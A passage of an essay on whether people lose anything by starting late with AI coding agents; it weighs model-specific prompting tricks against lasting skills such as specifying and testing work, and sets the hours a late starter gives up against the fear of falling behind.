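Both can be right if there are two kinds of skill. One is specific to the current model, such as knowing which instruction stops it from forgetting its task, and won't be useful for long. The other is knowing how to describe a job precisely, test the result and recognise a bad design. This skill lasts, and many people learn it without agents. In January 2026 Willison himself observed that people who had stopped coding years earlier could use the new tools very effectively, especially if they had management experience. His observation counts against the view that only long practice with AI is enough, but it doesn't show that beginners, who have neither kind of skill, would do as well.

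A late starter certainly loses the time the tools would have saved. If that is two hours a week, waiting a year loses 104 hours. If the tools don't yet save that person any time, waiting loses very little. Fear of falling behind is poor evidence of which case applies. Stannard, in *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race*, describes giving up nearly all leisure in 2026, apart from time with his children, to keep his agents busy. He got some great results, but concluded that the fear was nonsense, manufactured to sell something, probably AI computing time.
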